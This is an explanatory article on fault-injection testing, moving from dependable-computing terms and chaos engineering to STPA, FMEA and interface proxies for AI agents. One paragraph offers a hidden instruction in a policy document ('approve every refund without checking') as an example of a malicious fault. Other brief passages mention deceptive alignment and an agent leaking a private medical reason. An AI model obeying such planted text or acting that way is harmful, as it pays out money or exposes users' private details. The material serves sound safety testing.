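# Fault injection into components of integrated AI systems

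## What fault injection is and where it comes from

Fault injection is a testing method in which an engineer deliberately corrupts one part of a running system to see whether the whole carries on correctly, stops safely or does damage. The engineer may flip a bit in memory, cut a network connection, or replace a database's answer with a wrong one. Hardware engineers began injecting faults in the 1970s, software engineers adopted the method, and operators of large internet services later began using it on their live systems. It also suits AI systems built from several parts, such as self-driving software or a chatbot that can search files and send email, because one part's mistake becomes the next part's input.

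Engineers inject faults on purpose mostly because natural faults occur too rarely to test against. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that engineers at the streaming company Netflix had less confidence in their timeouts and fallbacks (default responses for when a service breaks) than in the rest of the code, because everyday traffic seldom exercises them. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) makes a similar point more formally, arguing that faults are the proper test input for a mechanism that exists to tolerate them.

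### Fault, error, failure

The vocabulary of fault injection comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people can justifiably trust. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The words "adjudged or hypothesized" fit most real accidents, where investigators have to infer the cause from the damage. In an injection experiment, the cause is less uncertain because the experimenter chose it.

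A component is a system whose output other components may use, so the chain from fault to error to failure can repeat from one component to the next. Suppose a cracked solder joint (the fault) leaves a temperature sensor holding a value of 15 degrees when the true value is 85 (the error). The sensor fails when it reports 15. For the cooling controller that reads this value, the sensor's failure is an external fault. The controller then computes a fan speed that is far too low, which is an error in its own state. It fails when it sends that speed to the fan, and the machine overheats as a result.

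An experimenter who wants to study the controller can send it the number 15 instead of cracking a solder joint. This shortcut makes fault injection practical in large systems, and Basiri and colleagues rely on it. To its callers, a service running defective code mostly looks like one that returns errors, and a service short of memory or processor time looks like a slow one, so injecting errors and delays can stand in for a long list of causes. They also mention that engineers in their field use "fault" and "failure" interchangeably. At the boundary between two components, the words describe the same event from different sides, but the distinction matters when deciding which component needs repair.

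The system that receives a fault is often the one that needs repair. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can cause an error only if the receiving system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that allows the external fault to take effect. The controller's vulnerability was that it had no check for a reading that drops 70 degrees in a second. Experimenters inject known faults to find internal faults like this one that they don't yet know about.

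Many errors never become failures because they disappear before they affect what the system does. This is called masking, and Avižienis and colleagues trace it to two sources. One is the system's structure, chiefly redundancy, which designers may have added for protection or left in by accident. The other is the system's behaviour, since the service may never need the corrupted piece of state, or the program may overwrite it in time. Masking happens constantly in working software. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) reports 84 million failed requests to the operating system from an email server and a file downloader, with no errors injected. Some of these errors have no visible effect because the application's own code absorbs them. Developers cannot tell from watching normal operation whether that code would still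 cope if the errors came more often.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of how the effect of a failure depends on the components downstream. Netflix has a bookmark service that stores the point where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the interface can start the video from the beginning, which is a small inconvenience for the viewer. In the other example, a service briefly returns an error, and a cache in front of it wrongly stores that error as a valid response. Other clients that make the same request then receive the stored error, even though the original problem may have cleared long before.

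An injected fault can have an effect only if it is activated, meaning that it reaches the running system. If a tester corrupts a component that the program does not call during the test, the fault is not activated and the test shows nothing about fault tolerance. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) reports such a case from experiments at the University of Texas, where many faults placed in input-output routines and system libraries went undetected because the programs used those routines less often.

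### The four parts of an experiment

Jean Arlat's group at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse gave the method its usual form. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990), in *Fault injection for dependability validation*, proposed injecting physical faults into a prototype, hardware and software together, to check whether its fault-tolerance mechanisms worked. The scheme that goes with this approach describes a series of experiments by four sets, whose initials spell FARM:

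- F, the faults to inject.
- A, the activations: the inputs and workload that exercise the system, and with it the injected faults.
- R, the readouts: what the experimenters record about the system's behaviour.
- M, the measures: the figures they compute from the other three.

A fault and a workload together determine which error appears inside the system, so the same fault under a different workload is a different test. For an unbiased estimate, Arlat and colleagues therefore recommend running many experiments, with both faults and workloads drawn at random from those expected in real operation. People new to the method tend to spend their effort on the faults (F).

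The readouts have to show whether the fault became active in each run, whether the system signaled an error, and whether it still delivered proper service. The 1993 paper arranges the possible outcomes as a graph. An assessment of how the system handles errors excludes runs in which the fault never became active. In the normal successful case, the system detects the error and then tolerates it. Arlat and colleagues warn that when the system seems to tolerate an error it never detected, the error may still be hidden in the system, or a mechanism nobody was observing may have removed it. A run with no visible event is even harder to interpret, because an inactive fault and a masked error look alike from outside. Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, call this a classical issue in testing.

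The best-known measure is coverage, the share of activated faults that the system handles safely. Like every figure from such experiments, it is conditional on these faults occurring. Arlat and Moraes point out that the experiments usually contain no information about how often such faults occur in service.

### From circuit pins to live services

Early injectors were physical devices. The survey by Hsueh and colleagues describes probes that force current into a chip's pins, sockets that sit between a chip and its board and alter the signals passing through, and chambers that expose a processor to heavy-ion radiation. Messaline, the Toulouse group's tool, could inject faults at up to 32 points at once, and its targets included a computerised railway interlocking system. A Swedish set-up called FIST exposed one processor to radiation and compared it with a reference processor to detect flipped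 bits. Researchers in Vienna compared pin-level injection, radiation and electromagnetic interference on one system and found that they produced different types of errors. Pin-level faults were better at exercising detection mechanisms outside the processor, while radiation and interference were better at exercising those in software, so testing a system with only one kind of injection may leave some of its defences untested.

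Software injectors followed because they need no expensive hardware and can target applications and operating systems. Some alter a program before it runs, while others interrupt it at a chosen moment and overwrite a register or memory location. However, they cannot inject faults into locations that software cannot access, and the added code may disturb the program under study.

Chaos engineering moved fault injection from the laboratory into production. Netflix started with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shut down the virtual machines hosting live services during working hours, so that engineers would design services to survive the loss. Later exercises made requests between services fail, or simulated the loss of an entire Amazon data-centre region. The manifesto *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, last updated in March 2019, defines the discipline as experimenting on a system to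 build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production, and sets out four steps. Engineers choose a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, predict that it will hold steady with and without a disturbance, introduce the disturbance, and try to disprove the prediction by comparing a disturbed group with a control group.

Netflix's bookmark experiment follows the recipe and fits the Toulouse scheme well. The prediction is that viewers can still watch videos when the bookmark service fails. The fault is a rule that makes every call to the service return an error. Real viewers supply the activations. In the example that Basiri and colleagues describe, the platform picks 1% of active users at random for the fault and another 1% as controls, and routes each group to its own small cluster of servers. The readouts include successful video starts, playback errors and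 processor load, and the measure is a statistical comparison of the two groups. Since the users are paying customers, the platform stops the experiment early if it detects too much harm, and all experiments together may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region.

*A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) treats the use of the production system as the main difference between chaos engineering and traditional fault injection. The experimenter can test the system at its true size and under its true workload, but she can observe less, must keep the slowdown tolerable, and risks corrupting data and losing money. This trade-off is rarely acceptable for a car or a medical system. However, the written prediction and the control group are easy to use in a simulator or on a test bench, and they are arguably the more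 valuable part of the method.

### What changes with AI components

An integrated AI system combines one or more trained models with other models or conventional software, and each part takes some of its input from another part's output. In a driving system, perception turns camera, radar or lidar signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a planner uses that list to choose a path. An assistant is usually built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Surrounding software gives the model tools by carrying out requests in its output, such as running code or making a payment, and placing the results in its next input. A model working in such a loop is commonly called an agent. Retrieval searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. To prevent misuse, the model may be trained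 to refuse dangerous requests, or separate classifiers may screen inputs and outputs. Every hand-over between these parts is a possible injection point, a place where a tester can introduce a fault.

The Netflix platform injects errors and delays, both of which calling code can recognise. An AI component can also return output that is well formed but wrong. A detector that misses a cyclist still returns a valid list, and a language model that gets a date wrong still returns a grammatical sentence. Both outputs pass a format check, and a metric such as the number of completed requests may also miss the error. Conventional software has silent faults too. Zhang and colleagues have a separate category for exception handlers that fail to behave as expected and leave no trace for the user or in the logs. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that testers need an oracle, an independent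 check on whether the run ended correctly or safely.

The same fault with the same input may also be harmless in one run and harmful in the next, because language models normally choose each word partly at random and small differences early in a task can send an agent down another path. Dependability engineers have long called faults "elusive" when they cannot reliably reproduce their activation. With AI components, the effects that follow activation can also be hard to reproduce. A single run is only one sample of the possible outcomes, and a failure after injection proves little until the tester knows how often the system fails without injection.

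In conventional code, a programmer decides in advance how a component responds to bad input, for example by writing a handler for an exception. A language model has no such branch for a suspicious document. It may flag a contradiction or query a second source, ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training, or act on the input as if it were true. None of these responses is good or bad in itself. Ignoring a false document masks the fault, but ignoring an accurate error message and inventing the missing result turns an explicit fault, one that was reported, into a silent one for the next component. Inspecting the program's source code will not show which response occurs or how often, so testers have to inject the fault and observe the result.

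### One fault, followed twice

An imaginary clinic has a prescription assistant with three parts. Retrieval fetches the patient's record. A language model reads the record and the patient's request, then drafts an order. An ordering tool checks that the drug exists, the dose is within the usual range and the patient number is valid, then sends the order to the pharmacy. A tester injects a single fault between retrieval and the model by replacing the record with last year's version, from before a doctor added a penicillin allergy. Every field is present, and nothing marks the record as old.

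In one run, the patient asks for a refill of blood-pressure tablets. When the model requests the record, the fault becomes active and the model's input now contains a false allergy list, which is the error. The allergy list has no bearing on the refill, which depends on the list of current medicines, and that list has not changed since last year. The model therefore drafts the right order and the tool sends it. The error disappears when the session ends, without any part of the system having detected it.

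In the other run, the same patient asks for something to treat a bacterial throat infection. The stale record produces the same error, but now the choice of drug depends on it. The model finds no allergy and drafts an order for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The model has failed, and its draft is a fault for the ordering tool. Amoxicillin is a real drug, the dose is normal and the patient number is valid, so the tool sends the order, and the whole assistant has now failed. The order waiting at the pharmacy is a hazard, a state that leads to harm under some conditions. A pharmacist with her own allergy records could still stop it, but this one has none. The patient takes the first capsule that evening and has an allergic reaction.

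If a tester had tried only the refill and checked only whether the order was right, she would have recorded the fault as tolerated. Repeating the throat infection case could also mislead her, because on another attempt the model might ask the patient about allergies before drafting anything.

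## Choosing what to break with STPA and FMEA

A tester working on a real system has more candidate faults than she can test. Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent made up of a language model, a search over the shop's policy documents, an order lookup and a tool that pays refunds. With five hand-overs between parts, eight kinds of fault to try at each, and ten steps in a conversation at which a fault could occur, she has 400 single faults. If she tries each fault with 50 typical customer requests, and repeats every run 20 times because the model's choices vary, she needs 400,000 runs. The 400 faults also form 79,800 pairs. In many of these runs the fault would not affect the result, as with the corrupted record in the blood-pressure tablet refill.

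Two methods of hazard analysis help testers choose which faults to inject before they run any tests. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start from unwanted outcomes and work back to the commands that could cause them. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), they start from individual components and work forward to the effects of each failure, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls forward chaining. Where a simulator makes many runs practical, a program can also search for dangerous faults automatically, but someone still has to define what counts as dangerous.

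### STPA: working back from losses

STPA starts from the observation that a system can cause harm even when every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the landing legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals, as expected, but the software requirements did not mention them, and the software cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Injecting a false touchdown signal into a simulated descent would probably have revealed the problem.

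The analysis has four steps, and the refund agent can serve as the example for each.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. For the shop, the losses are paying money it does not owe, leaving a customer without money she is owed, and letting private details reach the wrong person. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Analysts separate the two because designers can control the system but not its surroundings. A hazard may also leave time to act, according to conference slides on STPA for software (USENIX, 2025). For example, an excessive refund is a hazard while the bank can still recall the payment, and it becomes a loss when the recall period ends.

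The shop's analysts write down three hazards:

- The system has paid out more on an order than the shop owes.
- A refund that the shop owes is still unpaid after the promised date.
- A customer can read details of someone else's order.

None of these hazards names a component, because Leveson and Thomas warn that naming one so early makes other causes easy to overlook. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the system must never pay out more on an order than the shop owes".

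Next, the analysts draw the system's **control structure** as a set of control loops. A controller sends commands to the process it controls and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, its picture of the current state. In the shop, the support team publishes the refund policy and reads a daily log. Below the team, the language model commands the refund tool, which moves money through the payment system. The order record and the payment confirmation are feedback. The language model's picture of the order comes from whatever text is in its input.

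Drawing the diagram can already expose a weakness. The shop also has an email desk whose staff issue refunds through the same payment system, so two controllers act on one process and neither sees the other's actions. Leveson and Thomas describe this arrangement as quick to react but prone to coordination problems.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard, which can happen in four ways.

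| Kind of unsafe control action | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The agent does not issue a refund when the customer has returned the item in time |
| The controller gives the command | The agent issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has checked the returned item |
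| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps a customer's account on hold after a fraud check has ended |

The last kind applies only to commands with a duration, so the example is a hold on an account instead of a payment. A refund of the wrong amount belongs to the second kind. Each entry must state the context, because issuing refunds is the agent's job and is unsafe only in some circumstances. The context must be the actual situation, such as "the shop has already refunded the order", not the controller's model of it. Analysts list an unsafe command even if a safeguard should catch it. This suits fault injection well, since testers often want to test the safeguard itself.

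**Loss scenarios.** In the last step, the analysts work out why an unsafe command might occur, or why the system might not carry out a safe command properly. They look for causes in each part of the control loop: the controller, the feedback, the path from controller to process, and the process itself. Suppose the agent refunds an order twice. The model may have overlooked the first confirmation. The confirmation may have been lost, so the model received a timeout and tried again. Software between the model and the refund tool may have sent the command a second time after a network error, or the payment system may have executed one command twice. A safe command can also fail, as when the agent correctly orders a refund and the payment system accepts the command but never pays.

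These lists grow quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. That is still far fewer than 400,000 runs, and each scenario comes with a reason to expect harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) explains how to shorten the list. Analysts draw the full control structure, then follow up only the unsafe control actions that could lead to the loss they care about most.

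### From a scenario to an injection

Leveson and Thomas mention test cases among the uses of loss scenarios. To turn a scenario into an injection, the tester has to settle four things: the target, the fault, the moment and the pass condition. For the lost confirmation, they could be:

- Target: the refund tool's response to the model.
- Fault: a timeout message in place of the confirmation.
- Moment: the first refund command in the conversation, after the payment has gone through.
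- Pass condition: when the conversation ends, the payment ledger shows exactly one refund for the order, and the agent has not told the customer that the payment failed.

Testers can easily inject the fault at the wrong moment. If the injector blocks the command before the payment, a second attempt is the correct response, so the run doesn't test for double refunds. The tester can use the context of the unsafe control action to decide which situation to create, and the scenario to decide where in the loop to intervene.

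The pass condition comes from the constraint, and it should be precise enough for a program to check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to write such a condition, using the example of a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the private reason in an email to colleagues, although no tool has malfunctioned. From this kind of analysis, the paper derives requirements, one of which is that the agent must promptly notify everyone else attending an event it changes. The paper then tightens this requirement so that each update must be directly followed by one email to every attendee. A program can check the tighter version against a log of tool calls, without anyone having to judge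 what "promptly" means.

Some scenarios do not lead to an injection. If the refund policy contradicts itself, the shop needs to rewrite the policy, and corrupting a component would add nothing.

### FMEA: working forward from parts

FMEA is older and simpler than STPA. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Beyond the ML Model*. Analysts list the functions of each part and the ways each function could go wrong, which they call failure modes. For each failure mode, they note the effect, the cause and any existing control that might reveal it. They then rate three things from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is, and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

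To find failure modes, Rismani and colleagues checked whether a function could be lost, work only partially, do too much, or do something unintended. The shop's analysts do the same and arrive at this list, with invented ratings:

| Function | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the policy | Returns last year's policy | 7 | 5 | 8 | 280 |
| Find the policy | Returns only part of the policy | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
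| Read the order | Returns another customer's order | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Pay the refund | Pays, but the confirmation never arrives | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Pay the refund | Reports success without paying | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |

Multiplying the severity, occurrence and detection ratings can give very different failures the same score. An incomplete answer that makes a customer ask again scores 90 (3 × 6 × 5). An agent reading out a stranger's order also scores 90 (9 × 2 × 5), because its low occurrence rating offsets its high severity. Even failures with the lowest and highest severity ratings can both score 90 (1 × 9 × 10 and 10 × 3 × 3).

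Multiplying the ratings is also doubtful as arithmetic, because they are labels for ranges of unequal width. If each step on the occurrence scale stood for a doubling, a failure rated 6 would happen 16 times as often as one rated 2, but its occurrence rating would make the product only three times as large. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), an FMEA of quality checks in radiotherapy, notes that its scales for occurrence and detection are highly non-linear, but keeps the product for consistency and convenience.

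When choosing which faults to inject, it is better to sort by severity first and use detection to break ties. Occurrence should get the least weight, because a new AI product has little history from which to estimate it and an attacker can make a rare fault common. The tester also causes the fault herself, so its natural frequency does not limit what she can learn. A poor detection rating is a good reason to inject a fault, because the fault may go unnoticed.

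### The ranked list

The shop's analysts combine both lists, rate the scenario that only STPA produced on the same scales, and keep six injections.

| Rank | Target and fault | Moment | Pass condition | Severity, detection | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order lookup returns another customer's order | First lookup in the conversation | The chat contains no detail of that order, and the ledger shows no refund on it | 9, 5 | FMEA |
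| 2 | Policy search returns last year's policy, which allows returns for 60 days instead of 30 | Customer asks for a refund on day 45 | The ledger shows no refund unless staff approved it | 7, 8 | Both |
| 3 | Refund tool reports success without paying | First refund command | The nightly accounts check flags the order before the promised date | 6, 9 | Both |
| 4 | Order record updates ten minutes late, after the email desk has refunded the order | Agent looks up the order during the delay | The ledger shows one refund | 6, 8 | STPA |
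| 5 | Refund tool pays, but the model receives a timeout | After the payment on the first refund command | The ledger shows one refund, and the agent has not reported a failed payment | 6, 4 | Both |
| 6 | Policy search returns only the first half of the returns policy | Customer asks about an opened item | The agent gives the right rule or hands over to staff | 3, 5 | FMEA |

The stranger's order has moved from joint last place to first. The analysts found it with FMEA because they went through every function, while their STPA covered only the refund command and had not yet reached the messages that the agent sends. The incomplete policy is missing from the STPA results for the same reason. STPA did reveal the double refund through the email desk. An analyst looking for failures in single parts would miss it, because a ten-minute delay is within the order system's specification and the staff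 acted correctly.

The third injection tests the whole shop. The agent cannot detect that the refund tool is wrong, so the shop passes if any other part catches the error in time. Each row also keeps its link to a hazard and a loss, which will help if the results later go into a safety case.

### What the methods have produced for AI products

The 2023 study by Rismani and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of the two methods. They applied both to a text-to-image product. After interviewing eight industry experts and holding workshops with 15 artists, they analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with input and output filters, and using the finished product. FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes for the three stages, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions. Each method's total is 47, but the lists overlap and the counts don't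 measure how serious the entries are.

STPA and FMEA both revealed that a filter for non-English text also removes new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to build the filter. It also showed that a feedback loop was missing, because the product team adjusted the image model without seeing the output filter's results. A tester could imitate this kind of gap by withholding one component's reports from another.

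Each of the six analyses took the lead author 10 to 12 hours, not counting interviews and workshops, which is manageable for a small team. The authors call the work a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, they left out the image model's internal architecture, and they checked their findings against published literature instead of injecting faults. The study therefore shows that the methods generate plausible candidate failures for an AI product, but not how many of them would be real.

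Mylius observes that the developers of the most advanced AI models mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their published safety frameworks as ways to identify hazards, but describe no systematic method. He argues that STPA would make omissions easier to spot, though he concedes that other systematic methods might find the same causes. His main evidence on how much work STPA takes comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot for service reliability. Google estimates that finding the defects they identified in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is a hindsight estimate from a company that went on to adopt STPA, and it concerns conventional software. Mylius recommends that AI companies run their own pilot with one or two people, record the hours, and compare the results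 with what their current process finds.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates and give no figures, so the claim needs independent testing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), by contrast, describes cost as the main constraint on wider use. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, report that Google's reliability engineers have adopted STPA, and Google says in an article about its in-house training that it needs more people who can apply the method to software.

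Language models may reduce the labour. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half of a model's STPA outputs were judged correct in one earlier evaluation, and about half in another. Their own system also gives the model the control diagram and the list of hazards. They report high accuracy, but they tested it on an example from the public STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. These experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so current models may well do better. For FMEA, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) finds that language models speed up drafting but rate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. It seems sensible to use a model to add candidates and leave the ranking to people, since an engineer can quickly discard a bad suggestion but may never notice a missing one.

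A good list can still lead to uninformative tests if the system is too immature. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) put errors into documents for an early-stage auditing agent, using 120 document bundles and 220 runs. The runs with errors looked the same as the clean ones because known integration defects masked the difference. They sorted their monitors' findings with an adapted FMEA that used four severity levels and replaced detection with the breadth of a failure's impact. This sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 lesser ones to automated tracking. It was one synthetic test, but it suggests repairing whatever fails in every fault-free run before injecting anything.

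### Objections

Both methods depend on judgement, and analysts disagree. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts' backgrounds, biases and incentives, such as a company culture that favours fast launches, can affect what they list. Mylius argues that expert judgement may still be the best option where data are scarce and the possible harm is severe. Stricter procedures could help. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a formal way of building loss scenarios is more rigorous and repeatable, though it adds steps and takes longer to teach. Two analysts can also work separately and combine their lists, keeping candidates that only one of them found.

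This objection is less serious with fault injection than in an analysis done only on paper, because testers can measure detection. If the analysts thought the system would usually catch a lost confirmation, and it misses 30 out of 50, the measured rate replaces their estimate. Severity remains a judgement, but people tend to find it easier to agree on which of two failures is worse than on a score from 1 to 10. For example, they can usually agree that exposing a stranger's order is worse than giving an incomplete answer.

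Learned components pose a different problem, because nobody can draw a reliable control structure for the inside of a language model. An engineer cannot read its process model as a table of variables. As Doshi and colleagues point out, a tool output in the model's input can influence all later reasoning. The diagram may show the order record as feedback about one order, but a sentence in that record could also change how the model applies the policy. FMEA has a similar problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives "Deceptive alignment occurs" as an example of a failure mode, meaning that a model only appears to have the goals its developers intended. This may be a serious risk, but the description does not give a tester a specific interface or value to corrupt.

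To choose injections, analysts can treat the model as a single box and examine its inputs and outputs. This approach works best for agents with a fixed set of tools, and Doshi and colleagues deliberately consider only agents built for one task. An agent that can write and run its own code has no complete list of commands to check, so an STPA of it will have gaps.

The hardest objection to answer is that neither STPA nor FMEA finds problems that nobody imagined. Leveson and Thomas call their four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts in which an action is unsafe. In one of their examples, a car-rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the cars moved with their engines off and were disabled, and the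 ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst could easily have written "the device disables the car when no one is stealing it", but would still have had to think of ferries to foresee this problem.

A tester can partly make up for this by reserving some of her runs, perhaps a fifth, for faults drawn at random from all the hand-overs, including those the analysts considered harmless. She can also use real incidents. If a customer gets two refunds because she had two chat windows open, the shop can add that context to its list and inject the same delay with both windows running.

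## Specifying the fault and building the injector

A programmer could build the entry "Refund tool pays, but the model receives a timeout" from the shop's list in several ways. The timeout might affect one refund, or every refund until an engineer steps in. The timeout message might come back at once or after a minute. An agent could pass one version and fail another, so the tester has to make these choices herself and write them down as the fault model.

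### The choices that define a fault

A component's output can be wrong in its content or in its timing. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) sorts 833 reports of faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard interface. In one report, a server returned an empty result for links containing underscores although matching text existed, which is a content fault. In another, a tool for running code never finished and blocked everything after it, which is a timing fault. Output can also come too early, as when a refund confirmation arrives before the payment has gone through.

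A fault can be explicit or silent. An order lookup that returns "service unavailable" is explicit, while one that returns another customer's order is silent. The empty result was silent too, because an empty list is a valid answer. Even an explicit message can be misleading. In the shop's timeout case the payment succeeded, so the message is what Avižienis and colleagues call a false alarm. (They use "silent failure" for something else, namely a component that sends nothing at all.)

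The next property to specify is the fault's persistence. A permanent fault lasts until someone repairs it, such as a search index that still holds last year's policy. A transient fault clears by itself, such as a single lookup that times out during a restart. An intermittent fault comes and goes. For example, if one of three search servers holds the old policy, the agent may read "30 days" in one search and "60 days" in the next. Persistence determines which responses can work, since retrying resolves a transient timeout but wastes time on a permanent one.

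Severity is harder to set because it depends on what happens afterwards. Avižienis and colleagues grade failures by their consequences. In a minor failure, the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and in a catastrophic one it is orders of magnitude larger. The tester can only set the size of the deviation, and a small deviation can do great harm. A refund that is a penny short hardly matters, but an order number with one wrong digit may open another customer's order.

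The last choice is between accidental and malicious faults. A policy document that arrives cut in half is usually an accident, while one in which someone has hidden the sentence "approve every refund without checking" is an attack. Random sampling suits accidental faults, but tests for malicious faults need a deliberate search, because an attacker looks for the most damaging input and tries again when an attempt fails.

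The shop's entry is now one false timeout message, which replaces the whole confirmation of the first refund command after the payment has gone through. The fault is explicit, transient and accidental.

### Where to inject

The tester also has to choose an injection point. The four main options differ in how natural the resulting errors are, how precisely she can control those errors, and how much work each option takes.

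| Injection point | Example from the shop | Realism | Control | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a component | Change the refund tool's code so that it skips the payment | High, if the bug is typical | Low, since the bug may never run | High: source code and a new deployment for each fault |
| At its interface | Replace the refund tool's reply | Depends on how well the tester imitates a real failure | High: one call, one value | Low, once a proxy exists |
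| In its data store | Put last year's policy in the search index | High for stale or damaged data | Medium, since every reader sees it | Low to insert, higher to clean up |
| In the network | Delay or drop messages to the refund tool | High for outages and slow links | Good over timing, almost none over content | Low, with existing tools |

A tester can change a component's code and let the real software produce whatever error follows. This is natural, but the result depends heavily on who or what writes the bugs. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) injected bugs into OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud data centres. Some bugs came from ProFIPy, a tool with a fixed catalogue of common programming mistakes, and others came from two language models trained on real Python bugs. All three injectors changed the same 37 functions. Nearly all the bugs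 ran, but only 18 to 22 per injector caused a visible failure.

The kinds of failure also differed. In the 20 shared functions of OpenStack's compute service, faults from the catalogue caused seven silent failures and one crash of a whole service. Faults from one language model caused two silent failures and six crashes, and faults from the other caused four silent failures and five crashes. Two testers who both inject "realistic bugs" may therefore be testing quite different defences. Writing a new catalogue is also hard. *ProFIPy* (2020) cites earlier work showing that a new fault model takes more programming effort and expertise than the average user can provide.

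Many injected bugs never run. In *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, Natella, Winter and colleagues injected more than 10,000 bugs into components of ten C and C++ programs. The bugs corrupted data at the component's interface in 31.8% of experiments, or 55.6% when the researchers excluded bugs that never ran. These figures imply that about two in five bugs never ran. A tester can avoid these wasted experiments by writing wrong data directly into the interface.

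An engineer who injects faults at a component's interface has to imitate the component's failure herself. Simple injectors only return error codes, but Natella and colleagues found that real bugs often corrupted data without raising an error, and sometimes corrupted data and raised an error together. Most wrong values were close to the correct ones. A good interface injector should therefore be able to produce plausible wrong answers as well as error messages.

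Injecting faults into the data store is a good way to simulate stale or damaged records, because the real search and lookup code processes them as it would after a failed update. However, the fault affects every program that reads the store. If the oracle checks refunds against a ledger that the tester has corrupted, its results are worthless. Network tools can easily delay or drop messages, but they cannot change a 30-day policy to a 60-day one. For most agent tests, the interface is the best place to start.

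### MCP-Injector

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an interface injector called MCP-Injector. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, and the proxy passes requests on to the real server, so neither side needs new code. Every tool call goes through four stages:

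1. Observe: the proxy reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. Decide: it selects a fault from the fault profile, using a random number and the state of any fault already in progress.
3. Act: it forwards the call and alters the reply, delays it, or answers without contacting the server.
4. Record: it logs the event, so the tester can later see which faults fired.

The proxy has six fault operators. The last column shows how often each occurs in the study's fault profile.

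| Operator | What the agent receives | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | A reply with a wrong character in about 8% of its words | 1.4% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about 35% of its words replaced by random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong data type, such as a number instead of text | 4.0% |
| Explicit error | An error message | 71.2% |
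| Delayed response | The reply after an extra 30 seconds | 1.5% |
| Silent drop | Nothing, however long it waits | 8.2% |

A further setting passes every call through unchanged, as a control for the injector itself. If an agent does worse with this pass-through proxy than with no proxy, the proxy is affecting its performance. Iannillo and colleagues found no significant difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons, though they could not rule out a slight effect for one combination of model and framework. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call.

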